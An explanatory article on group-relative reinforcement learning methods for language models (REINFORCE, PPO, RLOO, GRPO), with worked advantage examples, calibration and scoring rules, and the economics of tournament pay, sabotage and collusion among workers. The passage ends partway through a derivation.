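# Relative-Performance Rewards for Sampled Language Model Outputs

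## How sampled answers are scored against one another

Group-relative training is a family of reinforcement learning methods for improving language models. The model answers the same question several times, a program or a second model scores the answers, and training makes each answer more or less likely according to how its score compares with the others. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, call such methods the default way to fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning. The best known, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), came out of work on mathematical reasoning in 2024. Economists had much earlier studied similar pay schemes, which set a worker's wage by comparing their performance with that of colleagues.

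### The training loop

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens. Researchers call the model in training a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Training changes this distribution.

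Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for each answer. In mathematics, a checker can compare the final result with the known solution and return 1 or 0, and in programming, it can run the code against tests. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2026) analyses this setting, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No such checker exists for an essay or a chat reply, so the reward comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, or from a judge, which is another language model with grading instructions. In all these cases, the aim is to maximise the expected reward, which is the average over many prompts and sampled answers.

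At each step the policy produces a group of G answers to a prompt, and the training program changes the model's parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \cdot \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

In the policy-gradient update, x is the prompt and yᵢ is the i-th answer in the group. θ is the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, Δθ is the change to them, and η is the step size. The term π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and the gradient ∇ of its logarithm is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise this log-probability fastest. The advantage A is a signed weight. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an answer with zero advantage contributes nothing to the update.

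Using the logarithm of the policy's probability π corrects for how often each answer is sampled. A policy samples high-probability answers more often, so an update on raw probabilities would reinforce them more for that reason alone. The gradient of log π equals the gradient of π divided by π, so each sample of a common answer produces a smaller update.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reaches the same formula from the simpler practice of generating many answers, keeping the good ones, and training on those as if a person had written them. This gives each kept answer a weight of one and discards the rest. Weighting all the answers by how good they are, with negative weights for the bad ones, also uses the answers that would have been discarded.

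### Why a baseline, and where to get one

Weighting each sampled answer by its reward gives the right update on average, but sampling noise, or variance, can make any single update far off. If a reward model scores three answers 7, 8 and 9, all three weights are positive, so the update pushes up even the worst answer. Because probabilities must add to one, the answers that the policy did not draw become less likely, and the answer scoring 9 gains on the one scoring 7 only over many draws. Subtracting a baseline of 8 changes the weights to −1, 0 and +1, so the same three samples now push the worst answer down and the best one up. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, A = r − b. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) proved that subtracting a baseline does not change the direction of the average update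 as long as the baseline does not depend on the answer itself.

One baseline that takes little compute is a running average of past rewards, but it mixes easy prompts with hard ones. If the policy solves nine in ten easy problems and one in ten hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, the running average settles near 0.5. A correct answer to an easy problem then earns +0.5, even though the policy usually solves such problems. A better baseline is the policy's expected reward on the particular prompt, which the training program has to estimate.

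Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, estimates it with a second network. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the method, and it became the standard for training language models on human preferences. The second network goes by the name of value model or critic. It reads the prompt and the part of the answer written so far, and it predicts the final reward. In the plain form that Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, write out, the advantage of token t in answer i is

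$$A_{i,t} = r_i - V(s_{i,t})$$

where s is the text up to that token and V is the critic's prediction. Other versions also blend in what the critic predicts at later tokens. This lowers the variance further but carries the critic's errors into the update.

PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. Trainers often take several steps on the same batch, and after the first step the policy differs from the one that generated the answers. PPO therefore tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and clips it. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and one with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. GRPO kept this clipping, along with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. The penalty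 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The critic takes a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, notes that the critic is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to train, because a reward model usually scores only the last token while the critic has to predict accurately at every token. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, count up to four models that PPO has to hold in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic.

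Models trained without a critic can outperform those trained with PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO solves a problem that language models mostly do not have. Classical reinforcement learning starts from a random policy, where noisy updates can wreck training, but a pre-trained language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. In their runs, PPO's clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and the reward fell as they relied more on the critic's predictions to reduce variance. A plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons won. That version still subtracted a learned baseline, so the evidence against the critic itself comes from a second method, which takes its baseline from the other sampled answers and also beat PPO on every dataset and model they tried. They tested only summaries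 and assistant replies, so it remains unclear how much a critic might help on long chains of mathematical reasoning.

### From REINFORCE to GRPO

Williams named his family of algorithms REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". In the notation above, the factor is the step size η, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus the baseline, and the eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability. He had small networks of randomly firing units in mind. He pointed out that his theorem gave no reason to prefer one permissible baseline to another, but people generally believed that comparing each reward with a running average worked better.

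The step to a baseline made of other samples came later. *ARMS* (2021), a paper on gradient estimation, traces it to Salimans and Knowles in 2014 as well as to Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*. Kool and his co-authors trained a network to plan short tours through 20 points, the travelling salesman problem. They drew several tours for each map and judged each one against the others. The part of the network that reads the map has to run only once however many tours follow, which keeps the extra samples cheap, and the method needed less data for the same performance. The name that stuck is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO, because the baseline leaves out the answer under evaluation:

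$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Two papers of February 2024 put group baselines to work on language models. Ahmadian and colleagues took up RLOO for learning from human preferences and treated the whole answer as one action, since the reward arrives only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* proposed GRPO, which subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

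$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Every token of an answer receives the same advantage. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per question from a pool of about 144,000 questions. Its 7-billion-parameter model reached 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, ahead of every open model of up to 70 billion parameters at the time. DeepSeekMath also argued that a relative advantage suits reward models because they are trained on comparisons between answers to the same question.

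DeepSeekMath still used a reward model to produce its rewards. Pairing GRPO with a simple right-or-wrong checker became common later, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the company that made DeepSeekMath. Replacing the reward model with a checker and removing the critic eliminates much of PPO's memory use. *Reasoning Curriculum* also omits the KL penalty, so it doesn't need a reference model.

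### Eight answers, two of them correct

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) introduces the method with a mathematics problem that the policy attempts eight times. Two attempts are correct and earn 1, and six are wrong and earn 0.

If two of eight sampled answers are correct, and rewards are 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. GRPO subtracts this mean, which gives +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one, then divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. RLOO instead subtracts the mean reward of the other seven answers. This baseline is 1/7 for a correct answer, because one of the others is correct, and 2/7 for a wrong answer, because two of the others are correct.

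| Method | What it does to the reward | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE without a baseline | nothing | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| PPO, if the critic predicts 0.40 | subtracts the prediction | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| RLOO | subtracts the mean of the other seven | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| Mean-centring | subtracts the mean of all eight | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | subtracts the mean of all eight, divides by the standard deviation | +1.73 | −0.58 |

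The GRPO figures use the population standard deviation, as Bay and Yearick do. Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, would give +1.62 and −0.54.

In the last three rows, the advantages in the group add up to zero, so the positive advantages of the two correct answers offset the negative advantages of the six wrong ones. Mean-centred advantages are (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantages, which here means 0.75 instead of 0.86. A slightly larger step size makes up for this constant factor, so the two methods are equivalent in practice. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes from prompt to prompt, so no single step size can undo the division.

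If six of the eight sampled answers are correct, the checker still returns 1 for each correct answer, but its GRPO advantage is only +0.58, a third of what it would be if two were correct. The two wrong answers each receive −1.73. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The policy learns nothing from such groups, and some training programs, including the one in *Reasoning Curriculum*, filter them out.

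### Three meanings of "relative"

In the eight-answer example, the reward is absolute because the checker returns 1 for a correct answer regardless of the other seven. The answers are compared only afterwards, through the baseline and the scaling. RLOO and GRPO are relative in this sense whenever the rewards come from a checker or from a reward model that reads one answer at a time.

In other methods the reward is a rank. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write long research reports. A judge's scores for single reports are hard to keep consistent across questions, so the judge instead compares small sets of reports on the same question and picks winners, which collect points and advance to the next round. After several tournaments, the points are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and become the main part of the reward. A simpler version compares every pair, so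 a report that beats five of the seven others earns 5/7. Under either scheme, a group of eight excellent reports can receive the same rewards as a group of eight poor ones. GRPO then subtracts the group mean from these rewards, so the reports are compared twice.

A reward can also depend on what the other answers contain. Gao and colleagues list several such rewards from recent work, most of them meant to stop a policy from giving the same answer every time. One multiplies an answer's quality by a term that grows with its distance in meaning from the rest of the group. In one of their examples, two answers each have quality 0.8, and the reward is 0.8 × (1 + 2d), where d is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they are the same. Each answer receives 2.4 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

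A rank also depends on the other answers in the group, so strictly speaking it is a group-dependent reward too. The practical difference is that win rates sum to a fixed total over the group, so one answer's gain is another's loss, whereas two answers can both earn a bonus for being unlike each other. This distinction matters for the baseline because the usual proof that a group average is harmless assumes that each answer's reward depends on that answer alone.

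### Calibration and the scoring of forecasts

The scoring described so far depends only on whether the answer is correct. A model can also express confidence in its answer, either explicitly or implicitly, for instance through the share of its samples that agree. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence will be correct.

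Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence (Bereket and Leskovec use ten) and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were correct. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets six right in each group, the gaps are 0.30 and 0, and the ECE is 0.15.

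A model's confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for every answer. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose two right answers have confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Halving every confidence would not change the AUC, but it could make calibration much worse.

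ECE and AUC describe a whole set of answers, but training needs a reward for each forecast, which a proper scoring rule can provide. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a forecast of 80% scores −0.22 if the event occurs and −1.61 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The same forecast scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not.

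Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, and exaggerating to 90% worsens it to 0.25. The expected log score likewise drops from −0.61 to −0.76. A rule that uses the probability given to the actual outcome as the score rewards exaggeration, because the honest report of 70% has an expected score of 0.58 and a report of 100% has one of 0.70.

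Bereket and Leskovec use the log score as the reward in group-relative training. Each sampled answer is a probability between 1% and 99%, and each group consists of several forecasts of one event, scored against the same outcome. If four forecasts are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% and the event occurs, their rewards are −0.51, −0.36, −0.22 and −0.11, and the 90% forecast has the highest advantage. If the event does not occur, the rewards are −0.92, −1.20, −1.61 and −2.30, and the 60% forecast has the highest advantage. An honest forecast between 60% and 90% has the highest advantage in neither case. It does best only when training averages over many outcomes with the right weights.

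## Paying people by relative performance

Subtracting a group average makes a noisy reward easier to learn from. Economists turned to relative pay because of a similar problem with noise. An employer usually sees only what its staff produce, which depends on luck as well as effort. A salesperson may sell little because they made few calls or because their region is in recession. A fixed wage gives them no reason to make more calls. Paying them more when they sell more gives them a reason, but it also makes their income depend on the regional economy, and people who dislike risk want higher average pay in return for bearing it. Relative-performance evaluation can reduce this cost by removing some of the luck from the measure used to set pay.

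### Shared luck

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains what pay should depend on. Under the informativeness principle, which he and Shavell published separately in 1979, a contract should use an extra signal if and only if it gives information about the worker's effort beyond what the output already shows. Holmström illustrates this with insurance against break-ins. A customer can take precautions to prevent a break-in, but once thieves are inside, the damage does not depend on those precautions. The customer should therefore pay a fixed deductible after any break-in, because the break-in is evidence of carelessness, and the insurer should cover the rest of the loss, however large.

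A colleague's output helps an employer judge a worker's effort when both workers face the same conditions, because it shows what the market or the weather was like and the employer can allow for that. If the two workers' luck is unrelated, the colleague's output doesn't show what conditions the worker faced, and including it only makes pay more random. Holmström proved this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). He concluded that "Competition per se is worthless" and that comparing workers is worthwhile only as a way of extracting information.

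A small calculation shows both cases. Suppose that each worker's output is effort plus shared luck plus individual luck, and that the employer bases pay on the worker's own output minus a fraction β of a colleague's. An extra unit of effort raises this measure by one whatever β is, so β affects only the risk. The variance left in the measure is

$$(1-\beta)^2\sigma_\eta^2 + (1+\beta^2)\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

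where σ²_η is the variance of the shared luck and σ²_ε that of each worker's individual luck. It is smallest when β equals the shared variance divided by the sum of the two.

| Shared variance | Individual variance | Variance left with no subtraction | With full subtraction (β = 1) | With the best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 (β = 0) |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3.75 (β = 0.25) |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.75 (β = 0.75) |

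Full subtraction doubles the noise when the workers share no luck and halves it when three quarters of the variance is shared. With more colleagues, the employer can subtract their average output, which tracks the shared luck more closely. Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives* (1983), point out that if shared and individual luck are both normally distributed, the average holds all the information about shared conditions that the outputs contain. In a large class, for example, the average mark shows how hard the test was. Sampled answers to one prompt share its difficulty in much the same way as students share the difficulty of a test.

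Holmström also warns in his lecture against filtering out luck that people ought to respond to. Oil executives do not control the oil price, but if their pay ignored it completely, they would have less reason to consider it when deciding how much to invest.

### A tournament between two workers

In a tournament, the employer pays workers by the order of their outputs, regardless of the size of the difference. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, worked out how much effort this produces. Two identical workers each choose an effort e at cost C(e). Each worker's output is effort plus luck. Whoever produces more receives the prize W₁, and the other receives W₂.

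Worker 1 wins if their lead in effort, e₁ − e₂, exceeds the difference in luck, which is worker 2's luck minus worker 1's. If G is the cumulative distribution of this difference, worker 1 wins with probability G(e₁ − e₂) and has an expected payoff of

$$W_2 + (W_1 - W_2)\,G(e_1 - e_2) - C(e_1)$$

Worker 1 takes worker 2's effort as given and works harder until another unit of effort costs as much as it brings in. The cost of that unit is the marginal cost C′(e₁). It brings in the prize gap multiplied by the rise in the chance of winning, which is the density g of the luck difference at e₁ − e₂. Worker 2 faces the same problem, so in equilibrium both choose the same effort and the density applies at zero:

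$$C'(e) = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0)$$

The density at zero measures how often two people who work equally hard nearly tie. Extra effort raises a person's pay only when it turns a narrow loss into a win. When luck varies more, near ties are rarer, so people have less incentive to work harder.

Suppose effort e costs e²/2, so its marginal cost is e, and the difference in the two workers' luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The density of that difference at zero is 1/(2√(2π)), or about 0.2, so a prize gap of 10 produces an effort of about 10 × 0.2 = 2. If the standard deviation doubled to 4, effort would fall to about 1, and the employer would need a gap of 20 to restore it. Each worker wins half the time regardless of the gap, because both respond to it equally.

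Adding the same amount to both prizes affects only people's willingness to enter. Suppose that each unit of output is worth 2 to the employer. The efficient effort is then 2, where the marginal cost equals the value of a unit of output. A piece rate of 2 per unit would produce this effort, and so does a tournament with a prize gap of 10. If competition between employers pushes average pay up to the value of average output, which is 4, the prizes are about 9 and −1. Lazear and Rosen compare this to a fair bet in which each worker receives the expected value of their output, 4, and stakes an entrance fee of 5 on winning. Workers who do not mind risk are equally well off under either scheme.

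A tournament has a practical advantage when rank is easier to observe than output. Sales are easy to count, and Lazear and Rosen note that salespeople typically earn piece rates. It is very hard to measure how much each candidate for chief executive would add to a company's profits, so companies compare how the candidates did in lower positions. Tournaments could also explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, though their skills have not tripled, because the president's salary serves as a prize that motivates the people below.

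#### Too little luck, or unequal workers

The formula fails when luck plays too small a part. If the standard deviation in the example were 1 instead of 2, the formula would give an effort of about 4, at a cost of 8. A worker who made no effort would save the 8 and lose only a half chance at the prize gap of 10, which is worth 5. Making no effort would be the better choice, so the equilibrium would not exist. Lazear and Rosen mention this problem in a footnote, and Nalebuff and Stiglitz prove that it arises whenever the variance of individual luck is small enough. *Confidence and Performance in Tournaments and Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) gives a sufficient condition for avoiding it. For equal workers with accurate beliefs about their ability, the prize gap times the steepest slope of the luck density must be less than the rate at which marginal cost rises. In the original example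 this product is about 0.6 and the limit is 1, so the equilibrium exists. With a standard deviation of 1, the product is about 2.4, which is above the limit.

Unequal ability weakens incentives for both sides. Suppose one worker in the original example starts 4 units ahead. Near ties are rare, because the density at 4 is only 0.027. Both workers cut their effort from 2 to about 0.27, because the favourite expects to win anyway and the other expects to lose. Subtracting 4 from the favourite's output would restore the effort of both. Lazear and Rosen recommend such handicaps when everyone knows who is more able. When only the workers know, the less able prefer to enter contests meant for the more able, so firms have to sort applicants by credentials and past performance.

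Workers' beliefs about their own ability also affect how hard they work. In Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's model, ability makes effort more productive, so people who moderately overrate themselves may work harder than an equally able rival. People who greatly overrate themselves work less because they expect to win without trying. As a result, a less able contestant can win more than half the time against a more able one.

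### Tournaments against individual contracts

If workers dislike risk, the employer can no longer be indifferent between a tournament and a piece rate. Lazear and Rosen compare the luck that enters each scheme. Under a piece rate, the relevant variance is the shared variance plus one worker's individual variance. In a tournament, shared luck cancels because it affects both outputs equally, but the rival's individual luck also counts, so the relevant variance is twice the individual variance. The tournament is therefore less noisy if the shared variance exceeds the individual variance. Even then, the piece rate may be better, because a tournament replaces a range of possible incomes with just two, one well above the average and one well below. In some of Lazear and Rosen's numerical examples, wealthier workers prefer the tournament and less wealthy workers prefer the piece rate.

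Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, proved general results comparing tournaments with individual contracts for any number of identical, risk-averse workers. They allowed individual contracts to take any form, not only a fixed rate per unit. When workers share no luck, the best individual contracts always beat the best tournament. To prove this, Green and Stokey start from any tournament and build a better contract. For each level of output, they calculate the average satisfaction, or utility, a worker with that output would get from the tournament, taken over everything the rivals might produce. A contract that pays exactly enough to provide this utility gives the worker the same incentive without the gamble on rank. People who dislike risk accept less money when it is certain, so the contract costs the employer less.

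When the shared luck varies widely enough, tournaments do better than individual contracts instead. A worker's own output is then such a poor measure of effort that the best individual contract is a fixed wage. The shared luck does not affect the ranking, so the tournament works as well as before. Green and Stokey also show that a tournament improves as more people join. With a very large number of workers, rank accurately measures output net of the shared luck, and the employer does almost as well as one who could observe that luck directly. With few workers, a ranking discards information that a better contract would use, so they do not claim that tournaments are optimal in general.

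Nalebuff and Stiglitz studied a different kind of shared luck, which changes how much an hour of work produces. Their workers see the conditions before deciding how hard to work, but the employer does not. In good conditions each unit of effort increases a contestant's lead by more, so everyone works harder for the same prizes, as they should when work is unusually productive. A piece rate adapts less well because good conditions raise workers' incomes, and richer workers value each extra unit of pay less. Nalebuff and Stiglitz consider this flexibility the main attraction of contests. Grading by percentile is flexible in the same way, because the same scale works for an easy test and a hard one.

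They also compared a single prize for first place with a single penalty for last place. With 100 contestants, someone who does no work gives up only a 1% chance of the prize, so the prize is a poor way to hold everyone to a high effort. The penalty works better because doing no work raises the chance of receiving it from 1% to near certainty. They also noted that contests can lead naturally cautious people to choose riskier methods.

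### Prizes when the designer does not know the luck

A tournament's designer needs to know how individual luck is distributed, because the density of near ties determines how much effort a prize gap produces. The designer doesn't need to know how the shared luck varies, which Green and Stokey count as an advantage when conditions keep changing. In *Robust Tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2026) suppose that the designer doesn't know the distribution of individual luck either, and look for the division of a fixed prize budget that produces the most effort under the least favourable distribution. The designer knows only an upper limit on the distribution's entropy, a measure of how widely luck is spread. Some limit is necessary, because if luck could vary without bound, near ties would become so rare that no prizes would motivate anyone.

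If the designer knows the distribution, the best scheme usually gives equal prizes to some number of top ranks and nothing to the rest. This puts the whole incentive at one cut-off, between the last rank with a prize and the first without. If near ties turn out to be rare at that cut-off, effort collapses. The robust scheme therefore spreads the incentive over the ranking. With very many contestants, someone who outperforms a share z of the others receives

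$$w(z) = -\ln(1 - z)$$

times the average prize. The median contestant gets about 0.7 times the average, the one at the 90th percentile 2.3 times, and the one at the 99th percentile 4.6 times. Prizes rise faster near the top because a step in the prize schedule goes to everyone above it. A step near the top goes to few people, so the same money buys a larger step.

With few contestants, the robust scheme is close to winner-take-all, but it gives something to every rank except the last. Winner-take-all becomes much riskier as the contest grows. When the cost of effort is quadratic, as in the example above, Drugov and Ryvkin's upper bound on its worst-case loss of effort rises from 35.5% with four contestants to 98.9% with ten. In their model, contestants are identical and can compete only by working harder.

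### Evidence on effort

Laboratory experiments can test the equilibrium formula directly because the experimenter sets the costs, the luck and the prizes. In Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987), *Tournaments and Piece Rates*, each participant chose a number to represent effort instead of doing actual work, and paid a cost that rose with that number. A random number represented luck. Under the tournament, the participant with the higher total of the two numbers won the larger prize. A summary of the study by Preuß, Schweda and Worch, also called *Tournaments and Piece Rates*, lists ten experiments, one of which ran for 25 rounds. The hypotheses included that average effort would be the same under tournaments and piece rates, and that its variance would be greater under tournaments.

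The theory predicted average effort in the tournaments fairly well, but behaviour differed widely between tournaments with identical rules. Choosing well is harder in a tournament because the best effort depends on what the rival will do, whereas a worker on a piece rate can calculate it without predicting anyone else's choice. Contestants with higher costs than their rivals also chose more effort than the theory predicted. Participants didn't do any actual work, but paid for the effort number they chose, so the experiment could test whether people find the equilibrium but not whether prizes make them work.

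Professional golfers put in real effort for public prizes, and their scores measure performance exactly. *Do Tournaments Have Incentive Effects?* (Ehrenberg and Bognanno, 1990) analyzed scores from the 1984 season of the men's tour in the United States. The tour divided nearly every purse in the same proportions, so richer events also had larger gaps between the prizes for each rank. An extra $100,000 in total prize money was associated with scores about 1.1 strokes lower over four rounds, adjusted for player quality and course difficulty. Players also did better in the final round when they had more money to gain from moving up. The link between total prize money and scores may not be general, since *A New Look at Incentive Effects and Golf Tournaments* (Orszag, 1994) found no clear effect of prize money in data from 1992.

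Chicken farming fits the theory of shared luck more closely. American poultry companies supply growers with chicks and feed, and pay each grower according to how their costs compare with those of others who raised flocks at about the same time. A heatwave or a poor batch of feed hurts all the growers, and the comparison removes much of its effect on pay. In *Testing the Theory of Tournaments*, Knoeber and Thurman (1994) studied one such company's records from the early 1980s. Raising or lowering all the prizes by the same amount did not affect the growers' performance, as the Lazear–Rosen formula predicts. They also found evidence that companies try to limit the problems caused by unequal ability, by handicapping growers or by avoiding groups of mixed ability.

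*Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) describes a case where relative pay failed. A British fruit farm paid its pickers a rate per kilogram that fell as the average productivity of the workers in the field rose. Anyone who picked faster therefore reduced everybody else's pay. Midway through the season the farm changed to an ordinary piece rate, and the average worker's productivity rose by at least 50%.

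The pickers had been holding back to spare one another. They held back more when they worked beside friends, but friends made no such difference under the piece rate. They also held back only where they could see each other work, which suggests they had a tacit agreement, since people acting from pure kindness would also have held back when unseen. The farm changed the pay scheme only once, so other changes during the season could account for part of the increase, but they would not easily explain why friends and visibility mattered. The Lazear–Rosen model rules out such agreements by assuming that contestants do not communicate or collude.

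### Sabotage

A contestant can also win by making a rival do worse, for example by withholding help or damaging their work. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that large prize gaps reward this behaviour as well as effort, because lowering a rival's output by one unit changes the comparison as much as raising one's own by one unit. Workers therefore harm each other until the marginal cost of doing so equals the prize gap times the density at zero, which also determines their effort.

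In the earlier example, this quantity is 2. Suppose that reducing the rival's output by s costs a worker 2s², at a marginal cost of 4s. Each worker still chooses an effort of 2 but also destroys half a unit of the other's output, so net output per worker falls to 1.5. Neither worker gains, because the harm cancels out in the ranking. With output still worth 2 per unit, each worker creates a value of 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 after subtracting the costs of effort and sabotage.

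Cutting the prize gap to 6 lowers effort to 1.2 and sabotage to 0.3, and raises the value created to 0.9, the most any gap can achieve here. A piece rate would create a value of 2, because it gives workers nothing to gain from harming each other. The tournament is therefore no longer as good as the piece rate, even for workers who do not mind risk. Lazear concluded that firms have a reason to keep pay fairly equal among people who can affect one another's work, even though smaller gaps weaken the incentive to work hard. Holmström cites this argument in his lecture when he warns that comparing people who work together damages cooperation or leads them to collude.

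Sabotage is hard to study in real workplaces because people hide it. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, ran an experiment in which people doing real work could sabotage each other. Students spent half an hour preparing letters and addressing the envelopes by hand, either for a piece rate or in a tournament with a prize for the best performance. In some sessions the students' assessments of one another's work affected pay, so they could hurt a rival's chances by undercounting the envelopes or underrating their quality. An independent assessment of the same envelopes showed how inaccurate the students' reports were.

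The tournament raised output above the piece-rate level when students had no opportunity for sabotage. When they could mark each other down, those in the tournament did so, and the gain in output disappeared. Carpenter and his co-authors attribute the lost effort to the students' expectation that rivals would undervalue their work, which gave them less reason to do it well.

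## Subtracting the group average

Relative pay can lead workers to collude or to harm one another. Subtracting the average reward of a group of sampled answers has no such effect if each answer's reward depends only on that answer, because the subtraction doesn't change the direction of the average update.

### Why a baseline drops out

Take one prompt x and a baseline b that does not depend on the sampled answer y. Subtracting b from the reward adds −b ∇log π(y | x) to the update. The average of this extra term over all the answers that the policy might give is −b times

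$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x) \;=\; \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi(y \mid x) \;=\; \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \;=\; \nabla_\theta\, 1 \;=\; 0$$

The sum on the left weights each answer's gradient by its probability, which cancels the division by π in the gradient of log π. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, the result equals the gradient of the total probability. That total is one whatever the parameters are, so its gradient is zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the same proof for single tokens, where the baseline may also depend on the text written so far.

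A policy with one parameter and two possible answers illustrates the cancellation. Suppose it gives the right answer with probability p = 0.1, and its parameter θ is the log-odds of that answer. The gradient of the log-probability is then 1 − p = 0.9 for the right answer and −p = −0.1 for the wrong one, and its average is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the average update is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With a baseline of 0.5, the right answer contributes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045 and the wrong one contributes 0.9 × (−0.5) × (−0.1) = 0.045, so the average update is still 0.09.

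In RLOO, the baseline is random because it is the mean reward of the other G − 1 answers, which the policy draws independently of the one under evaluation. For any particular set of other answers, the baseline is fixed, so the proof applies and the baseline term has an expected value of zero. Its average over all such sets is therefore also zero. This argument requires each reward to depend only on its own answer. If the other rewards change with the answer under evaluation, so does the baseline, and the proof fails. Gao and colleagues analyse this case.

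A baseline may therefore use any information that the answer under evaluation did not influence. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) uses such information to improve PPO's learned critic. The critic may read a reference solution, or the other answers in the group with their rewards, but not the reward or the later tokens of the answer it is evaluating. In one experiment, the policy had to predict a program's output from its input, or find an input that produces a given output. A critic that read the three other answers in the group led to higher training rewards than the group mean or an ordinary critic. Reading the other answers cannot change the average update, so the improvement must come from lower noise.

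### Counting the answer itself

GRPO's group mean breaks the condition, because it includes the reward of the answer under evaluation. Write bᵢ for the RLOO baseline. The other answers' rewards add up to (G − 1)bᵢ, so the group mean is

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{G}\,r_i + \frac{G-1}{G}\,b_i \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

Mean-centring shrinks every RLOO advantage by the same factor, as Bay and Yearick also prove. The factor is 0.5 for two answers, 0.875 for eight and 0.984 for 64. Venkatraman and colleagues note that this makes the estimate technically biased, but consider a constant factor unimportant. The factor would matter if a training program drew groups of different sizes for different prompts, because prompts with small groups would then count for less. RLOO would avoid this.

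The mean-centred update can also be written as a sum over pairs of answers. With hᵢ short for the gradient of log π(yᵢ | x),

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,h_i \;=\; \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i<j}(r_i - r_j)(h_i - h_j)$$

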